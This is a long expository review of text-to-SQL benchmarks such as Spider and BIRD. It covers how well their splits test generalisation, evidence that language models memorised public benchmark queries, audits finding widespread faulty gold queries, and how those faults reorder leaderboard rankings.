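New queries on familiar databases were harder for T5-3B than new databases were. Neither test fully covers the difficulty of the other, and a system used by a new organisation is likely to face both kinds of difficulty.

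The comparison is only approximate because the test questions differ, and the models trained on 3,282 questions for the familiar databases but about 7,000 for the new ones. Still, the larger model gained 12.9 points on new databases and only 5.5 on new templates, which suggests that a bigger language model helps more with interpreting column names than with composing queries.

Shaw and colleagues also tested T5-Base with only the database's name in place of the schema. It still scored 76.5% on the random split, compared with 82.0% with the schema, so it had learned most of what it needed about the tables from the training queries. On new templates, it scored 45.3% without the schema. Someone who saw only the random-split result could conclude that a text-to-SQL system hardly needs to read a schema.

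All five rows of the table use questions written by Spider's annotators, so the splits cannot explain the losses on GeoQuery or KaggleDBQA, where other people wrote the questions.

### Was the split invalid, or the claim too broad?

Researchers disagree about what the lower scores imply for Spider. In the more serious criticism, Chang and colleagues argue that the wording of Spider's questions is so close to its schemas that systems can succeed by matching words, without the understanding of meaning that the task is supposed to test. If they are right, a high score is poor evidence of that understanding, even on databases the systems have never seen.

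Gan and colleagues, who created Spider-DK, think some of the earlier drops were to be expected. They asked five computer science graduate students to write SQL for the GeoQuery question "how many major cities are there?" None got it right, because GeoQuery's annotators took "major" to mean a population above 150,000. Gan and colleagues also note that over 40% of Spider's queries are of medium difficulty, compared with less than 10% of GeoQuery's.

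This defence works for many questions in the older datasets, but not for Spider-Syn or the renamed columns in Dr.Spider. A person who can answer a question about courses can answer one about the curriculum without knowing any hidden convention. Gan and colleagues kept Spider-DK close to Spider's training data to avoid such conventions, and scores still fell by 20 to 32 points.

Whether a Spider score is good evidence depends on what someone concludes from it, as Freiesleben and Zezulka argue about benchmarks in general. A score of 70% supports the claim that a system will answer roughly 70% of questions about further databases assembled and annotated like Spider's, and none of the drops contradicts this. It does not support the broader claim that the system can answer ordinary users' questions about any unfamiliar database, and Spider-Syn is direct evidence against that claim. The database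 split was therefore sound, but "generalises to new databases" described a good score too broadly.

Splitting one team's questions differently could not have fixed this. KaggleDBQA came closer to testing the broader claim by changing who wrote the questions and what they saw while writing. With only eight databases and 272 questions, it can show a 50-point drop but cannot reliably rank two good systems.

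### How later models do on the altered questions

The scores above are for systems from 2019 to 2022, and newer language models have since brought considerably higher scores. *LEAF-SQL* (2026) reports execution accuracy for systems built on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which have long been superseded.

| System | Spider-Syn | Spider-Realistic | Spider-DK |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIL-SQL + GPT-4 | 72.2 | 79.5 | 71.2 |
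| MAC-SQL + GPT-4 | 75.2 | 81.0 | 73.6 |
| LEAF-SQL + GPT-4o | 76.9 | 82.7 | 77.9 |

These figures are not directly comparable with the exact-match scores from 2021, so the drop from Spider is a better guide to what remains difficult. MAC-SQL scored 86.8% on Spider's development set, so synonyms still lowered its score by 11.6 points, about half the drop for RAT-SQL with BERT. The three systems rank in the same order on all three altered sets.

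Older and newer results on Dr.Spider are easier to compare because both use execution accuracy. In *VCoT-SQL* (2026), from November, the best of three models scored 87.1% before the changes and 78.3% after them. It lost about 10% of its original score, compared with PICARD's 14%. The newer model was much better overall, but altered databases still caused the largest drops and altered queries the smallest.

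More text-to-SQL training does not help with every kind of change to the benchmark. *OmniSQL* (2025) trained general coding models on a large collection of artificial text-to-SQL examples. The resulting models mostly beat general language models on Spider-Syn and Spider-Realistic, but the two larger ones did worse on Spider-DK than the models they started from. *OmniSQL* attributes this to the original models' better grasp of common knowledge. This fits a result in *VCoT-SQL*, where having GPT-5.4 check a much smaller model's queries improved performance on Spider-DK more than on the five other benchmarks. A buyer choosing between a specialised model and its general-purpose original could therefore reach opposite conclusions from two altered versions of Spider.

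Researchers still test robustness on these sets. *SQLoom* (2026) uses Spider-Syn, Spider-Realistic and Spider-DK, and *DIVER* (2026) uses Spider-DK and Dr.Spider. All four are derived from Spider's development set, which has been public with its gold queries since 2018, and many altered questions keep the original query. A language model that memorised the original question and query might return that query when given the altered question. High scores on these sets are therefore weaker evidence of robustness for recent models than they would be if Spider's development questions had stayed private.

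## Language models that may have seen Spider: the Termite experiment

In 2018, systems learned the task mostly from Spider's own training set, so keeping the test databases out of that set was enough to make them new to the system. A large language model learns first from web text and public code chosen by its developer. Spider's development databases, questions and gold queries have been public since 2018, so a model may have trained on all of them before anyone tests it. If it has, the development databases are no longer held out for that model.

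A model could have memorized schemas, answers or both. Memorizing a schema gives it the tables and the links between them, but it still has to work out each query. A model that has memorized the answers can reproduce a query without working it out.

### Early checks on Codex

OpenAI trained Codex on code from GitHub, where Spider's development queries were available. In *Evaluating the Text-to-SQL Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Rajkumar, Li and Bahdanau (2022) tested it on Spider's development questions with different amounts of information about the database. Its execution accuracy was 8.3% with the question alone and 67.0% with the table definitions and three sample rows per table. If Codex had memorised the answers, the schema should have made much less difference.

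Codex's mistakes also did not look like memorized answers. Rajkumar and colleagues examined 100 queries that ran but failed the test suite, and judged 31 of them acceptable. Some returned a useful extra column, and others a name where Spider's annotators had chosen an ID. *Adapt and Decompose* (2023) also reports that language models prompted with exact fragments of the published file did not reproduce the rest of it.

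These checks are good evidence that Codex had not memorized the answers word for word, but they provide little evidence about whether it had memorized the schemas. The prompts contained only the question, with no hint of which database it was about, so Codex could hardly have used a schema it remembered.

### Building and encrypting Termite

Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Data Contamination of Large Language Models*, built Termite, a comparison set that no model could have seen. It has ten handmade databases and 202 questions, about five per database at each of Spider's four levels of difficulty. They avoided existing public sources, which Spider's creators had used.

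Termite was modelled on Spider's development set. It has an average of 4.0 tables per database and 5.6 columns per table, compared with 4.2 and 5.5 for Spider. In both, about a tenth of the column names are abbreviations. The questions are direct and need no outside knowledge.

Termite's creators distribute it in encrypted form and print the password in their paper, so any researcher can open it. A program that collects web pages for training will normally pick up only unreadable data. This protects against accidental contamination as long as nobody posts a decrypted copy, but it can't stop a developer who wants to train on Termite. It also doesn't prevent adaptive overfitting, because anyone with the password can score a system as often as they like.

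Testing an online model weakened Termite's protection, as with Spider's hidden test set, because Ranaldi and colleagues had to send OpenAI the schemas and questions, though not the gold queries.

A fair comparison also needs questions of equal difficulty. Ten people who knew SQL looked at 20 random questions from each dataset and tried to pick the correct query from three options. They averaged 91% on Spider and 94% on Termite, so Ranaldi and colleagues concluded that the two were equally hard. But recognising a correct query is easier than writing one, and with scores this close to 100%, this test could easily miss a real difference in difficulty.

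### Three tests of GPT-3.5

The model in these tests, GPT-3.5, is long obsolete, so the scores matter now mainly as a case study in detecting contamination.

Ranaldi and colleagues first tested whether GPT-3.5 remembered the schemas. They hid a quarter of the column names in each table, removed all the rows, and asked the model to fill in the missing names, counting only exact matches. GPT-3.5 recovered an average of 33.4% of the hidden names per database on Spider and 13.2% on Termite.

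In the second test, GPT-3.5 wrote SQL. It received each database's table definitions and some rows, described them in its own words, and then answered one question at a time without worked examples. Ranaldi and colleagues scored the queries by test-suite accuracy.

The third test repeated the second with less information. Ranaldi and colleagues kept the table and column names but deleted the foreign keys. They also deleted the sample rows, because matching values in two tables could reveal a link. They expected a model that remembered the databases to cope better with the missing links than a model that had never seen them.

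The table gives the results of the second and third tests, as average accuracy per database in per cent.

| Difficulty | Spider, full | Spider, links removed | Termite, full | Termite, links removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90.1 | 91.1 | 74.0 | 62.0 |
| Medium | 77.2 | 72.7 | 67.1 | 63.7 |
| Hard | 48.8 | 48.7 | 28.3 | 22.7 |
| Extra hard | 30.9 | 29.0 | 31.1 | 29.0 |

With full information, GPT-3.5 scored 10 to 20 points higher on Spider than on Termite at the first three difficulty levels, and no higher at the hardest. Removing the links lowered its Termite scores by 12 points on easy questions and almost six on hard ones, while its Spider scores at those levels barely changed. Ranaldi and colleagues concluded that contamination had caused overestimates of GPT-3.5's ability.

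### Is memory the best explanation?

Contamination is plausible here, but the experiment doesn't establish how much it raised the scores.

Someone who has never seen a database can still guess some of its column names. If a table called People has the columns `age` and `born_state` and one name is missing, they might well try `name`. Termite's creators matched Spider's share of abbreviations, but not how predictable its column names are. Most of Termite's databases also have Italian titles, such as `farmacia` and `voli`. If some of their column names are in Italian too, the language would make them harder for GPT-3.5 to guess, regardless of whether it had seen them.

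*When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) shows why a recovery rate needs a closely matched control. It tests whether models can complete entries from well-known tables and from altered versions of them. On a census table called Adult, the largest model scored 0.69 on the real data and 0.56 on a version with resampled values. The model could therefore have reached most of its score on the real table without remembering the rows.

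The results also vary widely between databases. GPT-3.5 recovered every hidden name in two Spider databases, `network_1` and `voter_1`, and none in six others. Without those two, Spider's average falls to about 25%. With databases as the sample, the 20-point gap between Spider and Termite is about 2.1 standard errors. The accuracy gaps on easy and hard questions are about 2.2 standard errors each, and the gap on medium questions is 1.2. These results suggest a real difference, but its size is very uncertain.

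On the six Spider databases where GPT-3.5 recovered none of the hidden names, it did about as well as on Spider overall, except on the hardest questions. The published results for each database show that it averaged 89% on easy questions, 80% on medium ones and 51% on hard ones. On the hardest level it scored 13%, compared with 31% overall, but only four of the six databases have such questions. If remembered schemas had produced its high scores, it should have done worse on the other levels too. This check is rough because hiding a quarter of the names leaves few to guess in each database.

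The third test is the weakest. On medium questions, accuracy fell by 4.5 points on Spider and 3.4 on Termite, which goes against the prediction. On extra-hard questions, accuracy fell by almost the same small amount on both.

The largest drop, on Termite's easy questions, is also hard to explain by missing links, because Ranaldi and colleagues describe easy questions as using a single table. The missing sample rows, which show how values are written, are a more likely cause. The drop is also only about six questions out of 50. On the hard questions, seven of the ten Termite databases kept the same score, two fell to zero, and one rose from zero to 50%.

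The gap may also exist because different teams built the two datasets. RAT-SQL could not have memorised Spider's answers from the web, yet it too did far worse on KaggleDBQA. A lower score on another team's databases therefore does not prove contamination.

Spider's own test set would have been a better control, because the same annotators wrote it and it was still hidden when OpenAI trained GPT-3.5. Ranaldi and colleagues used only the development set. DIN-SQL with GPT-4 scored equally on both sets, which gave no sign that GPT-4 had memorised answers. GPT-4 could still have memorised the schemas, because the databases in both sets came from the same kinds of public sources.

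### Separating schemas from answers

An experiment could separate the two kinds of memory by changing the questions and the schemas independently.

| Test material | Could remembered schemas help? | Could remembered answers help? |
|---|---|---|
| Published questions, original schemas | yes | yes |
| New questions, original schemas | yes | no |
| Published questions, all tables and columns renamed | no | only with the query's structure |
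| New questions, new databases | no | no |

A drop from the first row to the second would suggest that the model remembered answers, and a drop from the second to the fourth would suggest that it remembered schemas. Both comparisons need questions of equal difficulty, ideally by the same writers. Termite only allows a comparison of the first row with the last, so its results can't separate the two effects.

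The choice of new names also affects how a lower score can be interpreted. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026) replaces the names in 30 databases with codes such as `t_8e107` for a table and `c_06e4c` for a column. These codes stop a model from recalling the original names and from guessing what they mean, so either could explain a lower score. Replacing each name with a different but meaningful word mainly prevents recall.

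### Rewording the questions

In *SPENCE*, Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues (2026) looked for memorised answers by rewording questions. They had GPT-5 write ten paraphrases of each question, then ranked these by how much their grammatical structure differed from the original. A model that relies on having seen the original should do worse as the paraphrases differ more from it.

Safarzadeh and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1, which newer models have since overtaken. On Spider, every model lost more than ten points on the most distant paraphrases. On BIRD, released almost five years later, scores hardly changed. Two conversational benchmarks from 2019 fell in between, so the drop was smaller on newer benchmarks. The researchers read this as a sign that models had seen the older questions more often.

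They also tested other explanations for the decline. The distant paraphrases were not much longer than the close ones, and the decline persisted among paraphrases with a similar proportion of words in common with the original. In the failures they inspected, the paraphrase still contained the words that identify the right tables and columns.

That last check matters most, because synonyms alone had sharply lowered RAT-SQL's score on Spider-Syn, even though the model had not memorised test answers. Safarzadeh and colleagues inspected only a sample of failures, so weaker word matches may still explain some of the decline on Spider. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that older benchmarks may differ from newer ones in difficulty and annotation style.

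### Answering without seeing the database

A newer model provides much stronger evidence of memorised answers. In *LuthorSQL*, Memon, Jhaveri and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 only a question and the name of the database it referred to, with no schema and no way to query the data. Codex had failed a similar test in 2022, but it was not given the database's name.

The table gives the share of correct results without the schema, the share of queries that reproduced the gold query's text, and the share of correct results when the model could inspect the database. The text comparison ignores differences in spacing, capitals and quotation marks.

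| Benchmark | Questions | Correct without schema | Same text as gold query | Correct with database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider-Realistic | 508 | 94.7 | 92.3 | 92.7 |
| KaggleDBQA | 185 | 79.5 | 53.0 | 76.2 |
| BIRD, training questions | 348 | 79.3 | 48.3 | 80.2 |
| BIRD, development questions | 500 | 86.2 | 58.4 | not tested |

Guessing can't plausibly explain the model's result on Spider-Realistic. Deng and colleagues had removed most column names from the questions, so the model had to get them from somewhere else. The model's queries even abbreviated table names the way the benchmarks do. Rewording a published question therefore doesn't make it new to a model that can still link it to the stored query.

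KaggleDBQA shows how a clean test set can lose its value. In 2023, *Adapt and Decompose* used it to guard against memorisation, on the grounds that its evaluation files were not on GitHub. Three years later, Opus 5.5 reproduced more than half of KaggleDBQA's gold queries.

On Spider-Realistic, the model got ten more questions right without the database than with it. A leaderboard would rank the version without a schema above the version with one, much as Advising's question split favoured the template baseline.

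### Can a model remember the answers and still have the skill?

A model that knows a benchmark's answers may not depend on them to score well. To test this, Memon and colleagues had another language model reword the questions and rename every table and column in eight BIRD training databases, using meaningful words that shared nothing with the old names. On 177 questions, Opus 5.5 with access to the database scored 72.3% before the changes and 72.9% after, a difference of one question.

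This is good evidence that Opus 5.5 didn't depend on repeating stored text, but it could still have remembered the structure of a query. It also received candidate queries from a smaller text-to-SQL system, which had produced them from the original schemas before a program translated the names. Those candidates may have reduced the effect of the renaming.

Memon and colleagues also built eight databases, on subjects such as earthquakes, food and drug recalls, and World Cup matches, from public data dated July 2026 or later, after Opus 5.5's training had ended. The model answered 97.4% of 227 questions correctly. The questions are easier than BIRD's and often name the relevant columns, so this score can't be compared directly with the model's scores on older benchmarks, but it does show that the model can write correct SQL for databases it has never seen.

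Corrected gold queries offer another way to detect memorization, because a model that recites memorized answers will repeat the original mistakes. Memon and colleagues looked at 83 BIRD development questions whose gold result changed in a 2025 revision. Opus 5.5, again with suggestions from the smaller system, matched the old result 39 times and the new one 26 times. The smaller system alone matched the old result 15 times and the new one 24 times. These numbers are too small to rule out chance, but the method needs no new databases and could work on any benchmark that has published corrections.

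Neither the renaming nor the new databases involved Spider, so how much memory adds to a current model's Spider score remains unknown. Its effect on rankings is even less clear, because Memon and colleagues ran their memory tests on only one model. The closest evidence comes from Safarzadeh and colleagues, who repeated their Spider test on three models with paraphrases by Llama 4 Maverick. On the original questions, gpt-oss-20B scored 77.1%, and Llama 3.3 and o3-mini both scored 76.4%. On the most distant paraphrases, o3-mini led with 70.2%, ahead of gpt-oss-20B with 69.1% and Llama 3.3 with 68.4%. The gaps between models are small enough to be due to chance, but rewording lowered each model's score by six to eight points, several times the original gap between the highest and lowest scores.

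## BIRD: a hidden test set and faulty gold queries

Opus 5.5 could answer most of BIRD's public development questions without seeing the databases. BIRD's makers still keep its test set private, a protection that Spider no longer has. But outsiders can't check a private test set's gold queries for errors, and when they checked BIRD's public ones, they judged about half of the annotations faulty.

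### Large databases and supplied knowledge

Li, Hui and colleagues (2023) introduced BIRD in *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* because they thought earlier benchmarks' databases held too little data. A BIRD database has 549,000 rows on average, compared with about 2,000 for Spider, and the values are often untidy. One database stores salaries as text with dollar signs and commas, which a system has to strip before it can compute an average.

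| Part | Databases | Questions | Origin of the databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 69 | 9,428 | public collections |
| Development | 11 | 1,534 | public collections |
| Test | 15 | 1,789 | designed by BIRD's team |

Like Spider, BIRD splits its data by database. Li and colleagues took the training and development databases from public sites such as Kaggle. They designed the test databases themselves, using real tables, so that language models could not have seen these databases in training. Some of the tables may be public, but the schemas that combine them are new.

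Many questions come with a sentence of external knowledge, which the annotators recorded when the gold query depended on it. In a basketball database, for example, the sentence explains that "center" means `pos = C`. These sentences raised GPT-4's score on the hidden test set from 34.9% to 54.9%. Few real users would supply them, so scores that rely on them overstate how well a system would serve those users.

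Eleven native English speakers wrote BIRD's questions, and a separate team wrote the SQL. Two people independently wrote a query for each question, and experts stepped in when the two queries returned different results. This procedure doesn't catch a mistake that both people make.

The annotators disagreed most about DISTINCT, the SQL keyword that removes duplicates. BIRD's version of execution accuracy therefore ignores duplicate rows and row order. A list of cities can repeat a name without affecting the score, but this rule doesn't resolve whether a count should include the repeats.

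### Submissions and current leaders

Teams email the organisers to request a test evaluation and usually get results within ten days, according to BIRD's official page, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*. The leaderboard marks which entries used the supplied knowledge. It also has a separate track for single trained models, and Google Cloud describes this track as restricting complex preprocessing, retrieval and multi-step frameworks.

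As with Spider, testing some entries exposes the hidden questions to outside companies. *Spektr-SQL* (Kumar, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry from Amazon Ads in which a small model writes 36 candidate queries per question and two of Anthropic's Claude models check them. The Claude models run as online services, so testing the entry means sending the hidden questions to those services.

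*Agentar-Scale-SQL* (2025) reports first place in September 2025, with 81.67% on the hidden test set. In August 2026, Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL* gave the top score as 82% without naming the system. Agentar-Scale-SQL's score rounds to 82%, so it may still have been first. According to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*, Google's Gemini-SQL2 led among single trained models in June 2026 with 80.04%. GPT-5.5 scored about 72.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 about 70.9%. The Amazon Ads entry scored 78.31% in the same month.

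The leaderboard also lists a human score of 92.96%. Li and colleagues calculated it by scoring the annotators' first attempts at the test questions against the gold queries that the annotators and experts later agreed on. If the annotators shared a misconception, it could appear in both the first attempt and the gold query, and the answer would count as correct. The score therefore partly measures how well the annotators agreed with their own team.

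### Higher scores on the hidden test set

Almost every system on Spider's leaderboard scored lower on the hidden test set than on the development set. On BIRD's leaderboard in July 2024, 37 of the 38 entries with both scores did better on the test set, and the average gain across all 38 was 3.1 points.

BIRD's development set also predicted the top of the ranking much better than Spider's had. Among entries with both scores, the ten best on the test set came in the same order on the development set. Their order was easier to predict than on Spider, though, because their test scores ranged from 63.4% to 71.8%, while those of Spider's top ten were within two points of each other.

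The gain on the test set could be due to chance in which databases it contains. The correlation between results on the same database, *ρ*, could only be guessed for Spider. For BIRD, Kumar and colleagues report their scores for each of the 11 development databases, from 60.7% on a medical one to 90.7% on one about superheroes. An analysis of variance on these scores gives a *ρ* of about 0.04. With that value, the standard error of the difference between a development and a test score is about 3.6 points, which is more than the average gain.

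The test set may also have better gold queries. Its questions were in the last two of ten annotation batches, when the annotators had the most practice. Faults in the development set can account for a gap of this size. When BIRD's team cleaned that set in September 2023, ChatGPT's score on it rose from 37.2% to 42.2%, which is above its test score of 39.3%. The July 2024 leaderboard still listed the old score of 37.2%.

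Because the same team wrote both sets, a system that picks up the annotators' habits will do well on both. The close agreement between the two rankings therefore doesn't show that either ranking reflects how well systems write correct SQL.

### The audit

Arcwise, an AI company, had listed 161 faulty questions in BIRD Mini-Dev, a set of 500 development questions selected by BIRD's team. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did a larger audit of the same set in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*. They removed two duplicates and had an AI reviewer based on OpenAI's o3 model examine the remaining 498 questions.

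The reviewer receives the question, the supplied knowledge, the gold query and the schema. It tests the gold query step by step with small queries, then writes a report. One question is what percentage of the cards without a power value in a trading-card database are in French. The reviewer counted 31,053 such cards, of which 14,892 (48.0%) had a French version. The gold query returns 13.0% because it joins every card to all its translations and then counts each resulting row as a separate card.

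Two of the researchers independently checked every question the reviewer had flagged, and all four discussed any disagreements. They confirmed 228 of the 274 flags. Adding Arcwise's list brought the total to 251 faulty questions, and a search for similar faults elsewhere in the same databases raised it to 263, or 52.8%. The same audit found faults in 62.8% of the questions in a part of Spider 2.0.

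Jin and colleagues sorted the faults into four types. A question can have more than one.

| Fault | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| The query does not match the question | The question excludes the ends of a range, but the query includes them | 77 |
| The query misreads the database | The query for a student event's budget reads one row, though the budget can span several | 152 |
| The annotation relies on wrong outside knowledge | "K-12" stands for grades 1 to 12 | 28 |
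| The question is ambiguous | "Doctor's diagnosis" could mean a column in either of two tables | 78 |

The "K-12" question asks which state special school in California has the most pupils in grades 1 to 12. The supplied knowledge equates those grades with "K-12", and the gold query follows it. With the table names written out, it reads:

```
SELECT schools.School
FROM frpm JOIN schools
  ON frpm.CDSCode = schools.CDSCode
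WHERE schools.DOC = 31
ORDER BY frpm."Enrollment (K-12)" DESC
LIMIT 1
```

The K stands for kindergarten, so the query ranks schools by a number that includes children the question leaves out. A system that follows the supplied knowledge will still match the gold query, while one that correctly excludes kindergarten can be marked wrong only if the exclusion changes which school comes first.

Other faults show why two independent annotators were not enough. The California database has a column that distinguishes schools from school districts. The description file that BIRD's annotators used marks this column as "unuseful", and at least five gold queries about schools omit the condition that would exclude districts. Two annotators who trust the same description will make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't show that the query is correct.

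### Is half of BIRD really wrong?

The 52.8% figure includes 78 ambiguous questions, which some researchers would not call errors. Excluding all 78, even those that also have another fault, still leaves 185 questions, or 37%.

The audit could also have missed faults, because the researchers did not review every question that the AI reviewer passed. The reviewer found 138 of Arcwise's 161 faulty questions, but in a related project on BIRD's training set, described by Thinking Machines, a language model auditor caught only 24.5% of the faults that human experts flagged. The audit could have overcounted faults too, because the researchers saw the reviewer's explanation before they judged each flag, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

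The training-set project found at least one fault in 61.1% of about 2,500 sampled questions, and a wrong gold query in 52.1%. Its team included the four researchers behind the audit, so this is not an independent confirmation. However, training the open model Qwen3-235B on the corrected examples instead of BIRD's original training set improved its accuracy by 12% and 14% on two versions of Spider 2.0, whose questions were written by other people. The corrections should not have helped there if they reflected only the auditors' taste, so training on them does seem to produce better SQL.

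Klopfenstein and colleagues had also found many wrong gold queries in BIRD through an automatic search. The share of faulty questions depends on how strictly one judges them, but it is clearly large.

### Running 16 agents again

To see whether the faults affect the ranking, Jin and colleagues sampled 100 random questions from the full development set and corrected 48 of them. They changed the gold query in 41 cases, the question in 19 and the supplied knowledge in 17. In six cases they added rows to the database so that a wrong query could no longer return the right result by luck.

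The researchers then ran 16 agents, systems that take a language model through several steps, on both versions. These were all the open-source agents on BIRD's leaderboard in August 2025 that they could reproduce. Most ran on GPT-4o, which is now long out of date.

The table gives each agent's execution accuracy in per cent, with its rank in brackets. For the middle column, the researchers corrected only the gold queries and left the questions, knowledge and databases as they were.

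| Agent | Original | Gold queries corrected | All corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 73 (1) | 69 (13) | 71 (7) |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71 (2) | 71 (7) | 69 (11) |
| CSC-SQL | 67 (3) | 70 (10) | 74 (6) |
| GSR | 66 (4) | 75 (3) | 68 (13) |
| Alpha-SQL | 65 (5) | 76 (2) | 78 (3) |
| GenaSQL | 64 (6) | 75 (3) | 81 (1) |
| CHESS | 62 (7) | 80 (1) | 81 (1) |
| E-SQL | 62 (7) | 75 (3) | 70 (8) |
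| OmniSQL | 60 (9) | 71 (7) | 69 (11) |
| RSL-SQL | 60 (9) | 71 (7) | 76 (4) |
| DTS-SQL | 60 (9) | 58 (15) | 56 (15) |
| TA-SQL | 59 (12) | 74 (6) | 70 (8) |
| DIN-SQL | 59 (12) | 70 (10) | 70 (8) |
| MAC-SQL | 58 (14) | 70 (10) | 75 (5) |
| DAIL-SQL | 56 (15) | 63 (14) | 68 (13) |
| SFT CodeS-15B | 56 (15) | 58 (15) | 52 (16) |

After all the corrections, CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first. MAC-SQL climbed nine places, while OpenSearch-SQL and GSR each fell nine. The rank correlation between the original and corrected versions was only 0.32. The uncorrected sample ranked the agents much as the full development set did, with a correlation of 0.85, so unrepresentative questions do not explain the change.

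### How much of the new order is luck?

A score of 65% on 100 questions has a standard error of nearly five points. On the original questions, 12 of the 16 agents scored between 56% and 65%, too narrow a range to rank them reliably.

Comparing ranks also makes small differences in score look large. GSR fell from fourth to 13th even though its score rose by two points, because most other agents gained more. Seven agents scored between 68% and 70% after the corrections, so two questions separate eighth place from 13th. The correlation of 0.32 is imprecise because it is based on only 16 agents, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.7.

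The changes at the top of the ranking are harder to attribute to chance. CHESS went from 11 points behind Contextual-SQL to 10 points ahead, a swing of 21 points. Correcting the questions changed the marks on 33 of CHESS's answers and 26 of Contextual-SQL's. If those changes were independent, the swing would be nearly three times its standard error of about 7.4 points. That ratio somewhat overstates the evidence, because this pair was singled out for its large swing from 120 possible pairs.

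A more basic objection is that the corrected version is a different test. The agents received new wording for some questions and new knowledge for others, and they had to write their queries again. For CHESS, the published lists of changed marks on corrected questions add up to a net gain of 22, but its score rose by only 19. Three answers to uncorrected questions must therefore have gone from right to wrong, perhaps because of random variation between runs or a change to the schema description.

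The middle column largely answers this objection. In that version the agents faced the same questions, and the researchers wrote new gold queries that fit the question and knowledge as given, even where these contained errors. A system that accepted the K-12 definition would still be right. The rank correlation with the original is about 0.4, almost as low as with all corrections. CHESS comes first and Contextual-SQL 13th. But GSR stays near the top, in third place, so its fall in the last column came from the other changes or from chance.

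The added database rows lowered scores by only 1.3 points on average, and the rankings with and without them had a correlation of 0.95. This matches what Zhong and colleagues found on Spider.

### Why some agents gained more than others

Wrong gold queries may lower some systems' scores more than others' because a system trained on similar queries can learn their mistakes. Four agents in this experiment (CSC-SQL, OmniSQL, DTS-SQL and SFT CodeS-15B) used models fine-tuned for text-to-SQL. They gained an average of two points from the full corrections, while the other twelve agents gained an average of ten.

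The individual answers fit this explanation. Jin and colleagues examined 12 questions on which CHESS's answer was marked wrong at first and right after they corrected only the gold query. In five of these, the annotators had left DISTINCT out of a count, the case that BIRD's marking rule does not cover. On two of those five, SFT CodeS-15B had made the same mistake as the annotators, so its answers were marked wrong after the correction.

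Four agents are too few to be conclusive, and fine-tuned models also differ from GPT-4o in size and general ability. OpenSearch-SQL, which used GPT-4o without fine-tuning, lost two points as well. Still, a weaker system could plausibly overtake a better one by copying the annotators' mistakes.

### BIRD's own corrections

BIRD's team (2025) released a corrected development set on 6 November, about two months before the audit appeared. The audit's error rate therefore applies to an older version of the data, which many published scores still use. For the corrected set, five PhD researchers led a review of every question, with help from engineers and master's students. The team also thanked Arcwise and others for reporting faults.

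The team has also released a filtered training set on Hugging Face, with about 6,600 examples, down from 9,428. Outside researchers rely on these releases. *BIRD Obfuscation*, a dataset derived from BIRD, compared its questions with the two corrected sets and removed 2,739.

In the November release notes, BIRD's team does not respond to the audit, but it describes ambiguity as an inherent part of natural language and plans a new leaderboard setting in which systems can ask for clarification. This is a reasonable defence of ambiguous questions in general, but systems on the existing leaderboard cannot ask anything, so they have to guess which reading the annotators preferred.

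Even the example in the release notes has this problem. The question requires four facts about the school with the highest free-meal rate in a county, including whether it is a charter school and which grades it serves. The gold query returns ten columns, including the school's total enrolment and the county average. A system that returned only the four requested facts would therefore be marked wrong.

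The release also included scores for 16 language models on the corrected development set and the hidden test set. The models scored an average of 1.6 points higher on the test set, and the rank correlation between the two sets was 0.93. Among the 12 best models, whose test scores are within eight points of each other, it was still 0.88. This is some evidence that the hidden test set doesn't have large, uneven faults, which should have changed the order of the models. But all 16 models used the same basic prompt and, judging by their names, had no BIRD-specific training, so the comparison provides little evidence about systems that have learned the annotators' habits.

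### A test set that outsiders cannot check

Jin and colleagues audited the development set partly because the test set is hidden. The people who wrote the faulty development queries also wrote the test queries, but only BIRD's organisers can check how many of the test queries are wrong.

The leaderboard scores loosely limit how many gold queries can be wrong. If the top system scores 82%, its results differ from the gold results on only 18% of the test questions. Either at most 18% of the gold queries return a wrong result, or the system has reproduced some of the annotators' mistakes. An outsider can't tell which, and the score is good evidence of correct SQL only in the first case.

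Publishing the test set would let people check it but would also let developers train on it. Opus 5.5's recall of BIRD's public gold queries shows that this risk is real. The public development set is now easier to correct than the hidden test set but harder to trust as a test of new models.

The organisers could allow an outside audit and still keep the test set hidden. They could give independent experts a random sample under a confidentiality agreement and publish the error rate without the questions. A sample of 200 questions would estimate that rate to within about seven percentage points. The organisers could then correct the gold queries and rescore any answers they had kept. Spider's organisers apparently did not rescore earlier answers after making their own corrections.

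In the meantime, some researchers use a corrected public set. Thinking Machines reports that ReViSQL-K2.6, a model trained on corrected BIRD examples, scored 91.4% on the audited version of Mini-Dev, and 92.97% when it chose the most common result among 16 attempts. The second score is just above BIRD's human score, but the human score was measured on the hidden test questions, using unaudited gold queries. The corrected set fixes the faulty marking, but its questions all come from databases that have been public since 2023.

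### LiveSQLBench: hidden first, public later

The BIRD team has tried another solution in LiveSQLBench, a benchmark released in stages. Each release has a public development set and a hidden test set, which becomes the public development set of the next release. Outsiders can therefore check the hidden questions, but only after those questions have been used for testing. By then, people may already have chosen systems based on faulty scores.

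The first release, in May 2025, had 18 new databases and 270 tasks. According to the BIRD team's code repository, 180 tasks asked for data and 90 involved managing the database, such as changing its contents. A larger version followed with 22 databases and 600 tasks. The team says in the repository that it plans 50 new databases for each release. Both versions had fewer than half that many, which suggests that renewing the test set takes a lot of work.

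The design also responds to some of BIRD's weaknesses. The makers aim for unambiguous questions and mark answers with test cases written for each task. They give each database a collection of facts that build on each other, and the system has to find and combine the ones it needs instead of getting one helpful sentence with the question. These changes don't guarantee correct gold queries, because new questions need new annotations and nobody outside the team can check the hidden ones.

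Renewing the test set makes scores harder to compare over time. A system that scores 40% on one release and 45% on the next may have improved or may have faced easier databases, and the organisers can only tell which by running old systems on the new questions. Even within one release, a score of 40% on 600 tasks has a standard error of two percentage points, before allowing for the small number of databases.

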